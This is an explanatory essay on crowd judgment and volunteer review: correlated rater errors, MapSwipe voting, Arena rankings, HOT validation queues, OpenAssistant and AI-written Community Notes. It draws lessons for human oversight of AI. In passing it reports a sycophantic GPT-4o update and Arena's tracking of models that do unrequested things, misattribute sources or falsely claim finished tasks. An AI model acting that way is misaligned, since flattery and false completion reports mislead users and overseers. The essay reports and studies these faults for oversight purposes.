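The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would fluctuate. With n independent raters, this variance is one rater's variance divided by n. When raters' errors have a correlation of r, they partly add up instead of cancelling, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. With r = 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to 9.9. No number is equivalent to more than ten, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. In the example with the misleading questions,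 r is about 0.43, so even an unlimited crowd is equivalent to fewer than three independent raters.

Mappers' errors are often correlated because they come from a common source. Goodchild and Li point out that if a satellite image is out of position, every feature people trace from it will be too. Ten mappers who use the image will agree closely and all be wrong by the same distance. One person walking down the street with a GPS receiver would reveal more than another ten people tracing the image.

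The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every rater adds a point to any answer that looks well organised, this doesn't count as correlation, and averaging the ratings doesn't remove the extra point.

### How MapSwipe combines answers

Somebody has to decide how many MapSwipe volunteers must answer "yes" before a tile counts as containing a building, and the right number depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose three people look at each tile, each notices a building 80% of the time when there is one, and each reports one 5% of the time when there isn't. If their errors are independent, the possible rules perform like this:

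| Rule | Buildings found | Empty tiles wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "yes" | 99% | 14% |
| At least two | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

Flagging a tile after a single "yes" is a good rule if somebody will check the tile later, because a false alarm then wastes only a little time. Similarly, one person's report of a fault in an AI system can be enough to start an investigation, even if most users never saw the fault.

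Researchers measured how often MapSwipe volunteers agreed with each other in two early projects, in Madagascar and South Sudan. The projects ran in 2016 and early 2017 and together drew about 1.9 million answers. For each tile, the researchers calculated the share of volunteer pairs that gave the same answer. If three people say "no" and one says "yes", three of the six pairs agree, so the score is 0.5. The average was 0.90 in Madagascar and 0.87 in South Sudan. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only about 0.5 in both. When most tiles are empty, volunteers who almost always say "no" will often agree by chance.

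Volunteers disagreed mostly over certain kinds of images. When clouds hid the ground or the image was missing, some chose "bad imagery" and others chose "no". This split made up 47% of the disagreements in Madagascar. In South Sudan, the most common split was between "yes" and "no", often around large settlements. Volunteers also disagreed about small shapes that might have been houses.

The app caused some of the trouble. Volunteers tapped a tile to change its answer, and those who misunderstood the taps sometimes marked a whole strip of around 200 tiles as bad imagery when they probably meant that there were no buildings. An untapped tile counted as a "no", whether the volunteer had examined it or swiped past it. Three people who each swiped past a building would have been recorded as agreeing that it wasn't there.

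Disagreement is still worth recording. Fonte and colleagues argue that different labels for the same place can reveal something about it, such as a mixture of land types. A project can also use disagreement to decide which tiles need a better image or a more experienced mapper. Agreement is less informative because the study had no reference data to check the tiles everybody agreed on.

### When fewer volunteers do better

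Adding weaker volunteers can lower the accuracy of a group. Foody and colleagues studied 65 volunteers who labelled up to 299 satellite images with one of ten types of land cover, such as farmland. Three experts agreed on the correct labels. The number of images a volunteer labelled was a poor guide to their accuracy. Among those who labelled the most, accuracy for farmland ranged from 14% to 97%.

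The researchers estimated each volunteer's accuracy without using the experts' labels. Their method, a latent class model, treats the true type of land as unknown and asks which combination of true types and individual error rates would best explain the labels that people gave:

f(yᵢ) = Σₓ P(x) × Πₜ f(yᵢₜ | x)

Here yᵢ is the full set of labels for image i, and P(x) is how common land type x is. The last part multiplies the probabilities that each volunteer t would give the label they gave if the true type were x. Volunteers who often agree with reliable volunteers get a high accuracy estimate. When the model included all 65 volunteers, its estimates for the five most active closely tracked their real accuracy (R² = 0.94), but when it included only those five, there was almost no relationship.

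To see whether this could improve a map, the researchers ranked 14 volunteers by their estimated accuracy on the first 99 images, then combined their answers on the next 100 by majority vote. The best volunteer alone found 85.7% of the farmland. The best three found 89.3% and the best five 92.9%, but all 14 together found 85.7%, the same as the best volunteer alone.

These percentages correspond to 24, 25 and 26 out of 28 images, so the group identified only two fewer images with the nine extra volunteers. The measure also ignores false alarms, so somebody who labelled everything as farmland would have scored 100%. The model didn't pick the best possible team either, since Foody and colleagues found three volunteers who would together have identified all the farmland. The result is a useful counterexample to the idea that more volunteers are always better, but it doesn't show how many a project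 should keep.

The model also has a weakness that matters for AI feedback. It multiplies the volunteers' probabilities together, which assumes that, for a given true land type, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If most volunteers make the same mistake, the model may treat their answer as correct and lower its accuracy estimates for the people who were right. On a third batch of images, it estimated the average accuracy of the ten most active volunteers at 90%, when it was actually 75%. Shared mistakes could explain this overestimate, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

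### How Arena ranks AI models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses far more people than any of these mapping experiments, but it combines their judgments differently. Visitors write their own prompts, so each pair of answers normally gets only one vote, and a careless vote can't be outvoted. Arena relies on mistakes cancelling out across many prompts.

Arena can't rank models by how often they win, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents would look too good. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it ranks them instead. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, by finding the scores that make all the recorded results most likely. A win or a loss counts as two matches with the same outcome, and a tie counts as one win and one loss. Arena then rescales the scores for display and sorts them.

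Under this method, an unexpected result changes a model's score more than an expected one. If a top model beats a weak one, its score hardly moves because the formula already predicted a win. A loss to the weak model lowers its score by much more.

Huang and colleagues used this to test how secure the leading model's rank was. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the whole ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes (0.003%) changed the winner. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

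The researchers ran the same test on other rankings, including one of basketball teams:

| Ranking | Who or what decided each match | Matches removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Result of the game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
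| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The method searches for the most damaging votes to remove. Removing two at random would almost certainly not change which model leads Arena. The test shows that the two leading models were practically tied, so first place meant very little. Two votes would not move a model from 40th place to first. Basketball results are fragile in the same way, even though nobody has to judge who won the game.

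MT-bench's ranking was much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it used expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also compared only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the gaps between scores are wide, so the experts may not fully explain the result. Across the rankings that had both human and AI judges, neither kind of judge consistently produced results that were easier to overturn.

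Huang and colleagues suggest making public rankings more reliable by asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't separate good models from bad ones, and sending specialised questions to people who can judge them. Poetry and film recommendations were two of the most popular topics on Chatbot Arena, and even a careful voter may have little basis for preferring one answer to another on these topics.

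### What more votes can fix

Some of the error in a vote count is sampling noise, which arises because a different set of visitors would have voted a little differently. Halving this noise takes four times as many votes. When two models are evenly matched, the standard error of one model's share of n votes (roughly, its typical random deviation) is 0.5/√n, which is five percentage points after 100 votes and half a point after 10,000.

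Adding contributors doesn't reduce a bias they share. If two models are equally accurate but 53% of voters prefer the first because its answers are better laid out, either could be ahead after 100 votes. After 10,000, the first model's lead is about six standard errors, and it looks like the clear winner. The extra votes help if we want to know which model people enjoy reading, but if we want to know which one gets its facts right, they only make us more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

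Careless votes fall somewhere in between. If 10% of voters pick at random, a model that attentive voters prefer 60% of the time will win 59% of the votes, however many people take part. The order stays the same in the long run, but the gaps get smaller and chance can more easily reverse them. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. (Some people also distort votes on purpose.)

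Arena has become a large business. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the ranking and that annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion and draws tens of millions of visitors a month. The evaluations it sells to labs and companies use those visitors' feedback. Arena's website still invites the public to compare models and vote for free.

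With that many visitors, Arena can make sampling noise very small, at least for models that appear often. It has also begun to rank models on alignment, meaning whether they behave as people intend. IT之家 lists three faults that the ranking covers: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when they haven't. Votes alone would be a poor way to detect wrong attributions, because visitors can't spot them without looking up the source.

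## Validation: how a second volunteer checks the first

In validation, one volunteer finishes a piece of work and a second inspects it, then accepts it, corrects it or sends it back. The second volunteer sees the first one's answer before forming a judgment, and can't be outvoted, because validation doesn't combine several people's answers to the same question the way a vote does.

Validation also differs from a comparison with reference data because a validator usually works from the same satellite image as the mapper. To check the typhoon damage tags in the Philippines, by contrast, field teams visited the buildings. Missing Maps' *How to Validate Mapping* asks validators to check that features are correctly placed and tagged, and that the mapper has drawn everything the project's instructions call for. Many validators start with an automatic tool that lists suspicious items, such as overlapping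 buildings. The tool can't detect missing buildings, so the validator still has to search the image for them.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) describes validators as mentors who should explain mistakes to newer mappers as well as check their work. Nobody may validate their own work, and project managers often set a minimum level of experience for validators.

### How a task moves through the Tasking Manager

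*Process Analysis in Humanitarian Voluntary Geographic Information* (Herrera-Murillo, Ochoa-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) describes how each square of a project, called a task, moves through HOT's Tasking Manager. A mapper picks a task or takes a random one, and the system locks it so that nobody else works on it at the same time. The mapper then opens the satellite image in an editor and draws what the project asks for, usually buildings or roads.

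Mappers who think they have drawn everything mark the task as mapped. Otherwise they release it for someone else to continue, or report that the image is too poor to use. They can also split a crowded task into four smaller ones, and split those again. If a mapper forgets to release a task, their lock on it expires after two hours, but their saved edits remain on the map.

Once a task is mapped, a validator locks it, opens the same kind of editor and decides whether it is well mapped. The validator then marks it as validated, which finishes the task, or as invalidated, which returns it to the mappers.

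The editor and the Tasking Manager are separate programs. When a mapper saves, the edits go straight into OSM, where anyone can use them, while the Tasking Manager records only the state of the task. So validation comes after publication, and errors in an invalidated task stay on the map until somebody fixes them.

### Minutes of work and weeks of waiting

A later, larger study, *Collective Intelligence in Humanitarian Voluntary Geographic Information* (Herrera-Murillo, Ochoa-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), analysed 746 projects created between December 2021 and December 2023, in which 38,893 contributors completed 312,289 tasks. It reconstructed each task's history from about 1.85 million logged states.

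The median mapping session lasted 2.1 minutes, and a typical task needed one or two sessions. The median validation took 4.1 minutes, after a median wait of 13.2 days for a validator. In their earlier analysis of the same projects, Herrera-Murillo and colleagues calculated that a typical task had nobody working on it for 99.94% of its lifespan.

Validators are scarce. Advanced mappers, those with at least 500 changesets, made up 6.5% of contributors but carried out 98% of validations. People at HOT told the researchers about the shortage, and HOT's Asia-Pacific hub also complains of it in the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Humanitarian OSM Team/Open Mapping Hub*. The shortage is long-standing. In *OSM humanitarian mapping and its learning curve*, Masters (2016) wrote that validation reassured aid workers who didn't know OSM, but that many projects were never fully validated. In *HOT Data Quality Internship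 2021*, Candy (2021) reports that HOT had interns work through a backlog of unvalidated projects that year.

The 13.2 days may well understate the problem, because the study covers only completed and archived projects and leaves out any that were still in the queue.

Long waits make validation less useful for teaching. Commenting on a diary entry by the validator Adrian Shobrooke, another experienced mapper says that people are most likely to act on feedback that reaches them within twenty minutes, and that after a month it is pointless. Missing Maps' *Learn to Validate* says validators needn't notify a mapper whose work is more than two weeks old. In low-priority projects, where the median wait was 27 days, most finished tasks were more than two weeks old before anyone checked them.

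### The arithmetic of a backlog

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, links the length of a queue to the time spent in it:

backlog = arrivals per day × average wait in days

As a hypothetical example, suppose mappers finish 500 tasks a day and each task waits 14 days on average. Then 7,000 tasks are waiting at any time. The study reports a median wait, but this calculation requires the average, which a few very long waits can push far above the median.

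Checking 500 tasks a day at four minutes each takes about 33 hours of validators' time daily, or 33 people giving an hour each. If extra volunteers made a one-time effort and checked 3,500 of the 7,000 waiting tasks, the backlog and the wait would both halve, and they would stay at that level as long as the regular validators kept pace with the mappers. But if a run of mapping events raised arrivals to 600 a day and validators still checked 500, the backlog would grow from 7,000 to 10,000 in 30 days, and a newly finished task would then wait 20 days to be checked.

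Rejected tasks add to validators' workload because they need checking again. If validators reject a share q of tasks at every check, each task needs 1/(1 − q) checks on average. For 500 new tasks a day, that means about 515 checks if q is 3% and about 590 if q is 15.5%.

Review delays would also be a problem for a volunteer project that checked reports about a chatbot. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after finishing the rollout. If a report had waited two weeks for a reviewer, the model it described would no longer have been in use. Sorting reports by urgency would help, as it seems to in humanitarian mapping. But tasks in urgent mapping projects still waited a median of 4.7 days, which is too long for a fault like the one in GPT-4o.

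### What validators send back

Herrera-Murillo and colleagues also examined the result of each task's first validation. They excluded tasks that mappers had split or whose lock had expired, leaving 281,653. Validators invalidated 5.9% of the tasks that beginners had marked as mapped and 3.1% of those from advanced mappers. They invalidated 8.8% of the tasks that several people had mapped and 3.0% of those mapped by one person.

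Collaboration may not have caused many of those extra rejections. In the raw figures, the odds of rejection (invalidated tasks divided by validated ones) were roughly three times as high when a task had several mappers. When the researchers used logistic regression to hold experience, difficulty, priority and other factors constant, the odds ratio was only 1.55. The researchers think that tasks often pass between mappers because a beginner left one unfinished or wasn't sure it was good enough.

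The same adjustment makes experience look more important. In the raw figures, the odds of rejection for advanced mappers are about half those for beginners, but in the regression they are about a third. One likely reason is that advanced mappers do more of the work on difficult projects.

Results also varied with a project's priority:

| Priority | Median wait for a validator | Invalidated at first check | Tasks where validation took longer than mapping |
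|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27.0 days | 3.1% | 61.4% |
| Medium | 6.8 days | 4.0% | 57.9% |
| High | 3.8 days | 5.6% | 50.4% |
| Urgent | 4.7 days | 15.5% | 27.5% |

People may map badly in a hurry, but the last column suggests that validators behave differently too. In low-priority projects, validators often spent longer on a task than the mappers had, perhaps because they were correcting the mapping themselves. In urgent projects, they may have sent faulty work back instead, which would raise the invalidation rate even if the mapping was no worse.

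The low overall rate is also less reassuring than it looks because many tasks had few or no buildings, which left little opportunity for mistakes. In the earlier analysis, Herrera-Murillo and colleagues found that buildings covered a median of 0.06% of a task's area, and at least a quarter of tasks had no buildings on the map.

### Why "validated" doesn't mean correct

A task is validated when a single experienced volunteer finds it acceptable. Herrera-Murillo and colleagues therefore call validation a measure of credibility rather than accuracy, since it rests on the validator's standing. Usually only one person judges each task, so the log can't show how often another validator would have disagreed.

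Validators would probably disagree with each other fairly often. Shobrooke (2025), in *HOT Validation*, complains that HOT has no real standards for judging mapping and no training in how to apply them. He has seen validated tasks that were missing clearly visible rivers, even though the project instructions asked for them. He suspects that both mappers and validators had got used to projects about buildings and roads and hadn't read the instructions.

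Shobrooke sorts validators into three types. Some, often new to the job, approve or reject a task with little comment. Others reject it and explain to the mapper what went wrong, sometimes with pictures. The third type used to do that but got tired of writing comments nobody read, and now fixes everything without telling the mapper. A commenter describes starting with the second approach and giving it up because the projects stalled when mappers never came back to correct their work.

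Official advice encourages some of this repair work. Missing Maps recommends rejecting a task if many features are missing, but finishing and validating it if it only needs squarer corners or one or two more buildings. In one of its sample messages to mappers, the validator reports adding some missing buildings and roads and marking the task as validated, so the task counts as a success in the statistics.

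The invalidation rate can be much lower than the original error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of finished tasks contain a serious error and validators notice 70% of these, or 14% of all tasks. If they repair half of those themselves and send half back, the invalidation rate is only 7%. Another 6% of all tasks pass with their errors intact.

The study has some evidence of such repairs. Among tasks where validation took up an above-median share of the working time, only 1.5% were invalidated, compared with 7.4% of the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that validators were correcting the work. Empty squares could produce a similar pattern, though, because a mapper can finish one in seconds and a validator has little to reject. OSM's edit history could help distinguish between these explanations, but the Tasking Manager doesn't record which edits belong to which task state,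 so matching them is laborious.

No published study seems to have tested whether validation makes the map more accurate by comparing the same tasks with reference data before and after. The nearest is a 2021 study of seven slum sites in Africa and Asia, summarised in the GIScience Blog's *OSM data quality analysis for different stages of the mapping process*. Volunteers first mapped the sites remotely through the Tasking Manager, then local mappers surveyed them on foot. Remote mapping had captured between 0% and 84% of the buildings, depending on the site. It did worst in Karachi and Dhaka, where the roofs are too close together for people to tell the buildings apart from above.

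The slum study didn't isolate the effect of validation, but a validator looking at the Karachi image would have had as much trouble as the mapper. A second look is more likely to help when the mapper missed a house or gave a road the wrong tag.

### More validators, or several at once

Herrera-Murillo and colleagues suggest letting less experienced mappers validate in groups and combining their answers by vote. MapSwipe already does this in pilot projects. Three beginners would need about 12 minutes in total per task if each took as long as a validator does now. That is more work, but beginners make up 91% of contributors, so the queue could still move faster.

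A vote can reject a task, but somebody still has to repair it. Beginners also tend not to stay, and the median beginner in the study took part in only one project.

Some work takes more effort to check than to redo. The mapper who recommended quick feedback to Shobrooke no longer validates projects about buildings. With the right software, he can draw a new building in two or three clicks, fewer than he needs to straighten a badly drawn one. Volunteers who review AI answers may have the same problem. Someone who knows a subject well can sometimes write a good paragraph faster than they can find and fix every mistake in a bad one.

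### OpenAssistant

LAION's volunteer project OpenAssistant was a large experiment in applying peer review to AI feedback. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that the volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations. One person wrote an opening question, and others wrote competing replies as the assistant. Further volunteers added follow-up questions, so each conversation branched like a tree. The organisers broke the work into single steps so that a volunteer who left halfway would leave little unfinished.

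Other volunteers reviewed each message. Under the settings the paper reports, a message needed three reviews and a score of at least 0.6 to pass. If the score was the share of reviewers who approved, two out of three were enough. Reviewers marked spam and abuse and rated qualities such as politeness and creativity. They were also supposed to look up whether a reply was factually correct, and to skip it if they couldn't tell. The paper doesn't measure how many reviewers looked up the facts, which a mapping validator can rarely do.

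Volunteers also ranked competing replies, and the organisers combined three rankings of each set. Suppose two people rank the replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. Everyone prefers both A and B to C, and two out of three prefer A to B, so the combined order is A, B, C. Sometimes the majority preferences form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The organisers therefore accepted the strongest preferences first and ignored any later one that would complete a circle.

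This system mixed validation with voting. Three peers, rather than one senior volunteer, judged each message, and they passed or failed it without rewriting it. A small group of moderators handled reports of abuse and could delete messages. The site gave them a "Trollboard" listing the users whose contributions had drawn the most complaints. Users earned points on ordinary leaderboards for completed tasks, and part of the reward for a reply depended on how others rated it.

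Volunteers spent most of their effort on checking. They completed over 625,000 tasks, but the released data contains only about 153,000 messages written by people. Even allowing for deleted messages, most tasks must have been labelling and ranking.

Volunteers liked writing opening questions so much that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 never got past the opening question, and only 10,968 were complete. A small number of very active users contributed a large share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented.

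### What the reviews achieved

The paper offers some evidence that the reviews removed bad material. An automatic detector gave deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for messages that stayed, and also scored deleted messages higher for insults and sexual content. But these scores are little evidence of factual accuracy, which Kilcher and colleagues did not check against independent answers. They also accept that some volunteers may have pasted in text from ChatGPT despite a ban. The organisers searched for telltale phrases and removed what they found, but could have missed fluent machine text without them.

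Training on the data had modest effects. On a set of standard tests, the average score of the open model Falcon rose from 72.3 to 74.0, while a smaller model, Pythia, stayed at 60.3. On a programming test, the best OpenAssistant model solved 20% of the problems and the ChatGPT model of the time solved 72%. These results also depend on the strength of the underlying models, and some of the models were trained on other datasets too, so the scores don't isolate the quality of the volunteers' work.

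The rankings were the data closest to preference votes, and their benefits were mixed. When the team used them for RLHF, the language model's rating in one comparison rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on the programming test fell from 20% to 15%. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the volunteers had ranked the wrong material, because they compared replies written by people, whereas the reward model later had to score replies written by an AI. Careful reviewing would not have fixed that, because the problem was what the organisers had asked people to rank.

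The project closed within a year of its start. Kilcher announced the end in a video on 24 October, which Willison (2023) summarises in *4th November 2023*. Kilcher considered the project a success because other teams had used the dataset in training, but running the infrastructure and the moderation teams had become more work than the organisers could justify. LAION still links to the final version of the data.

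The project therefore still cost money to run, even though volunteers wrote and reviewed the messages. Somebody had to keep the servers going, deal with complaints and organise the moderators. A permanent project to monitor AI systems would have those costs every year.

### Checking the checkers

Humanitarian mapping has a partial check on its validators. After a project is finished, an experienced mapper is supposed to review the whole area again. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Third pass validation* explains that this can reveal faults at the edges between tasks, such as a road that stops at the boundary or a building that two people have both drawn. Someone who checks one square at a time can easily miss these. The reviewer can also send feedback to the validators.

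The third pass uses the same satellite image as the first two, so it can't reveal anything the image doesn't show. Shobrooke adds that the final check tends to find badly squared or clashing features but miss simple mapping errors.

Tests with known answers can show what volunteers are able to see, and they can also measure how well a validator works. If a validator catches 14 of 20 planted errors, their estimated success rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Twenty items are enough to identify someone who approves everything, but too few to rank two good validators. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, or the test will make validators look better than they are.

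OSM can't plant errors on the live map because anyone might rely on them, so a test of its validators would have to use a separate copy or old tasks that someone has since verified. An AI project can plant test conversations more easily, because they mislead only the reviewer.

Besides measuring validators with planted tests, organisers can audit the work that validators accept. They draw a random sample of it and compare it with better evidence. If 20 of 200 sampled tasks contain a serious error, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The estimate is almost as precise for a project with a million tasks as for one with ten thousand, so even a small team could run a useful audit. Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If 3% of tasks were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

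An audit only adds another opinion unless the auditor has better evidence. Someone auditing a map can visit the place or use a sharper image, and someone auditing an answer about the dose of a medicine can consult a pharmacist. Someone auditing a vote on which of two poems is better has nothing to look up, and can do little more than ask the same person again a month later to see whether the answer has changed.

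## Review of machine output: volunteers who check what AI has drawn or written

Mappers increasingly check buildings and roads that a computer has drawn, as well as other people's work. On the social network X, volunteers rate corrections to misleading posts, and AI systems now write many of the corrections. Both jobs are close to what volunteers would do if they helped oversee AI.

### Buildings that software has drawn

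A computer vision model learns to propose buildings by training on aerial images in which people have outlined them. It then estimates the probability that each pixel of a new image belongs to a building, and other software turns the likely patches into outlines. Microsoft has published more than a billion building outlines made by such models.

Rapid, an OSM editor developed at Meta, shows machine-drawn buildings and roads in a separate colour over the satellite image. Each one enters OSM only if a mapper selects and accepts it. The mapper can adjust an outline first, or leave out a proposal that matches nothing in the image. With HOT's tool fAIr, mappers train a model on buildings they have outlined in their own area, then review what it proposes nearby.

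OSM requires anyone who wants to import a dataset in bulk to check its licence, publish a plan on the wiki and discuss it with the community before uploading. Similar rules apply to automated edits, where a program changes many features without a person looking at each one. It is hard to tell afterwards whether a mapper really looked, because a building examined carefully and one accepted by reflex can look the same in the database.

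Mappers have long disagreed about how much machine-made data OSM should accept. Supporters argue that many poor regions have few buildings on the map and that accepting a good outline is quicker than tracing one. Opponents worry about misplaced outlines, outlines of demolished houses, and rocks mistaken for huts. They add that anyone who wants unchecked outlines can download them from Microsoft. That last argument seems right, because copying the outlines into OSM improves them only if somebody corrects the bad ones.

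### Sending volunteers to the doubtful tiles

Most of a rural satellite image contains no buildings, so checking every tile wastes time. Vargas-Muñoz, Tuia and Falcão (2020), in *Deploying machine learning to assist digital humanitarians*, used a model to decide which tiles people should see first. They compared OSM's existing buildings with the model's predictions and gave each tile a score for how much the two disagreed:

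D = Σᵢ |mᵢ − pᵢ|

For each pixel i, m is 1 if OSM has a building there and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the model's estimated probability of a building. If the model assigns a 90% probability to a building that OSM lacks, each of the building's pixels adds 0.9 to the score. Volunteers started with the highest-scoring tiles, and the model learned from their corrections and reranked the remaining tiles. The work stopped when few of the last 100 tiles had needed a correction.

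Nine computer science students who had never used OSM tried this on two areas in Tanzania and Zimbabwe. After viewing about a quarter of the tiles, they had been shown 98–99% of the wrong annotations. Vargas-Muñoz and colleagues call these errors "corrected", but they count every error shown to a student, whether or not the student fixed it properly. The result therefore shows that the ranking worked, but is much weaker evidence of how well the students reviewed the tiles.

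The stopping rule also depends on a good model. In a simulation on another Zimbabwean dataset, where the predictions were weaker, a reviewer who stopped once fewer than 10 of the last 100 tiles needed correction would have found only 53% of the errors. Lowering the threshold to fewer than two raised that share to 98% but more than tripled the number of tiles to check.

In 2019, Herfort and colleagues divided the work differently, using a model to classify the tiles where its confidence was high and leaving the rest to MapSwipe volunteers. In test areas in Guatemala, Laos and Malawi, this cut the volunteers' work by at least 80% and produced slightly better settlement maps than volunteers did alone.

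Neither method flags a tile where the model is wrong with high confidence and nothing contradicts it. If OSM lacks a building and the model misses it too, the disagreement score is close to zero. The easiest remedy is to have people check a random sample of low-scoring tiles. Without these checks, a project can't tell a tile with no errors from one with errors the model doesn't detect.

### Footpaths and disaster photographs

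Some machine output needs a lot of correction. In *Reliable, Routable, and Reproducible*, Zhang, Howe and Caspi (2024) used a model to draw pavements and street crossings in Washington State, then had people correct them in a modified version of HOT's Tasking Manager. Five student interns with two hours' training made some of the corrections, and a commercial annotation team made the rest.

The researchers wanted to know whether the map could be used to route a pedestrian across an intersection. They divided each area into cells around its intersections and listed which pairs of sides a person could walk between in each cell. Their score is the number of these connections that appear in both the new map and an expert's map, divided by the number that appear in either. If each map has ten connections and they share eight, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

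In three test areas, the model alone scored between 0.31 and 0.47, and human review raised the scores to between 0.84 and 0.88. However, the reviewers were not volunteers, and the remaining errors could be wrong paths they accepted or missing paths they didn't add.

PhotoMappers, a volunteer project that began in 2017, works out where photographs of American disasters were taken. Volunteers look for clues such as road signs and shop names, and administrators check their answers. *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find the same locations by matching each photograph to street-level and satellite images. The software ranked the right place first for 40.9% of photographs and in its top ten for 69.5%.

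A list of ten candidates could save a volunteer a lot of searching. But for three in ten photographs, every place on the list was wrong, so the volunteer would need to reject them all and start again. The study doesn't test how often volunteers would reject a wrong list. It also can't show whether people or software locate photographs more accurately, because it treats the volunteers' locations as the truth.

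Li and colleagues also asked two AI models that handle both images and text to explain why a photograph matched a place. They compared the explanations with those of a stronger model, after two experts had checked a sample of the stronger model's explanations. The better model's explanations matched this reference 67% of the time. They were more reliable on general layout, such as how buildings sit along a road, than on landmarks and signs. This suggests leaving landmarks and signs to volunteers, although a disaster may have damaged these features.

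### How Community Notes works

Community Notes on X is the largest example of volunteers reviewing AI-written text. X, then called Twitter, began it as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

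The algorithm doesn't ask raters about their politics. It looks for the values that best explain all the past ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be, and fᵤ is the rater's position on a scale that in practice closely follows left and right. fₙ is the note's position on the same scale, so the last term captures approval that comes from the rater and the note being on the same side. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, is what remains after these effects are accounted for.

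Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. Everyone on the left approves of the first note and everyone on the right rejects it, while three-quarters of each side approve of the second. The first note would win a simple vote, 90% to 75%, but politics explains its support. Weighting the two sides equally gives the first note 50% approval and the second 75%.

The algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it. Notes without a verdict keep the status "Needs More Ratings", which is sometimes misleading. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that a note may have dozens of ratings and still keep that status because its support comes from one side.

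### Few notes appear, and most are late

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, but 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, leaving 7% of all notes on display. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024.

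Raters find a smaller share of notes helpful in languages with fewer notes. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, they found 10.9% of notes helpful in languages with over 1,000 notes and 7.3% in those with 100 to 999. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no notes rated helpful.

For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median delay of 10.4 hours before somebody writes the first note and another 7.2 hours before that note gets a verdict. Across all topics, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours before a post gets its first helpful note.

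*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours from post to displayed note. That is far quicker than the two weeks a finished map task typically waits for a validator, but the paper also reports that a post gets half its reposts in about 6.25 hours on average. If the remaining reposts kept halving at that pace, about 87% of all reposts would happen before the note appeared.

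### AI begins to write the notes

In September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes. Outside developers can run these AI writers, whose notes are labelled as AI-written. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs the programme.

A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes before volunteers see any of its work. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

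hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A writer with 15 helpful notes, five unhelpful ones and 80 without a verdict has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can submit 500. A writer that sends volunteers many poor notes therefore soon has to send fewer.

The share of visible notes written by AI still grew quickly. In an early count reported in Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator. Indicator objects that a few hobbyists and researchers now hold power that was supposed to belong to a broad community. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes.

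Whether AI notes succeed more often than human notes depends on which notes are compared. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares 1,614 notes from the researchers' own AI writer, which they ran for three months, with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) and the R Street Institute compare notes across the whole platform.

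| Study | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
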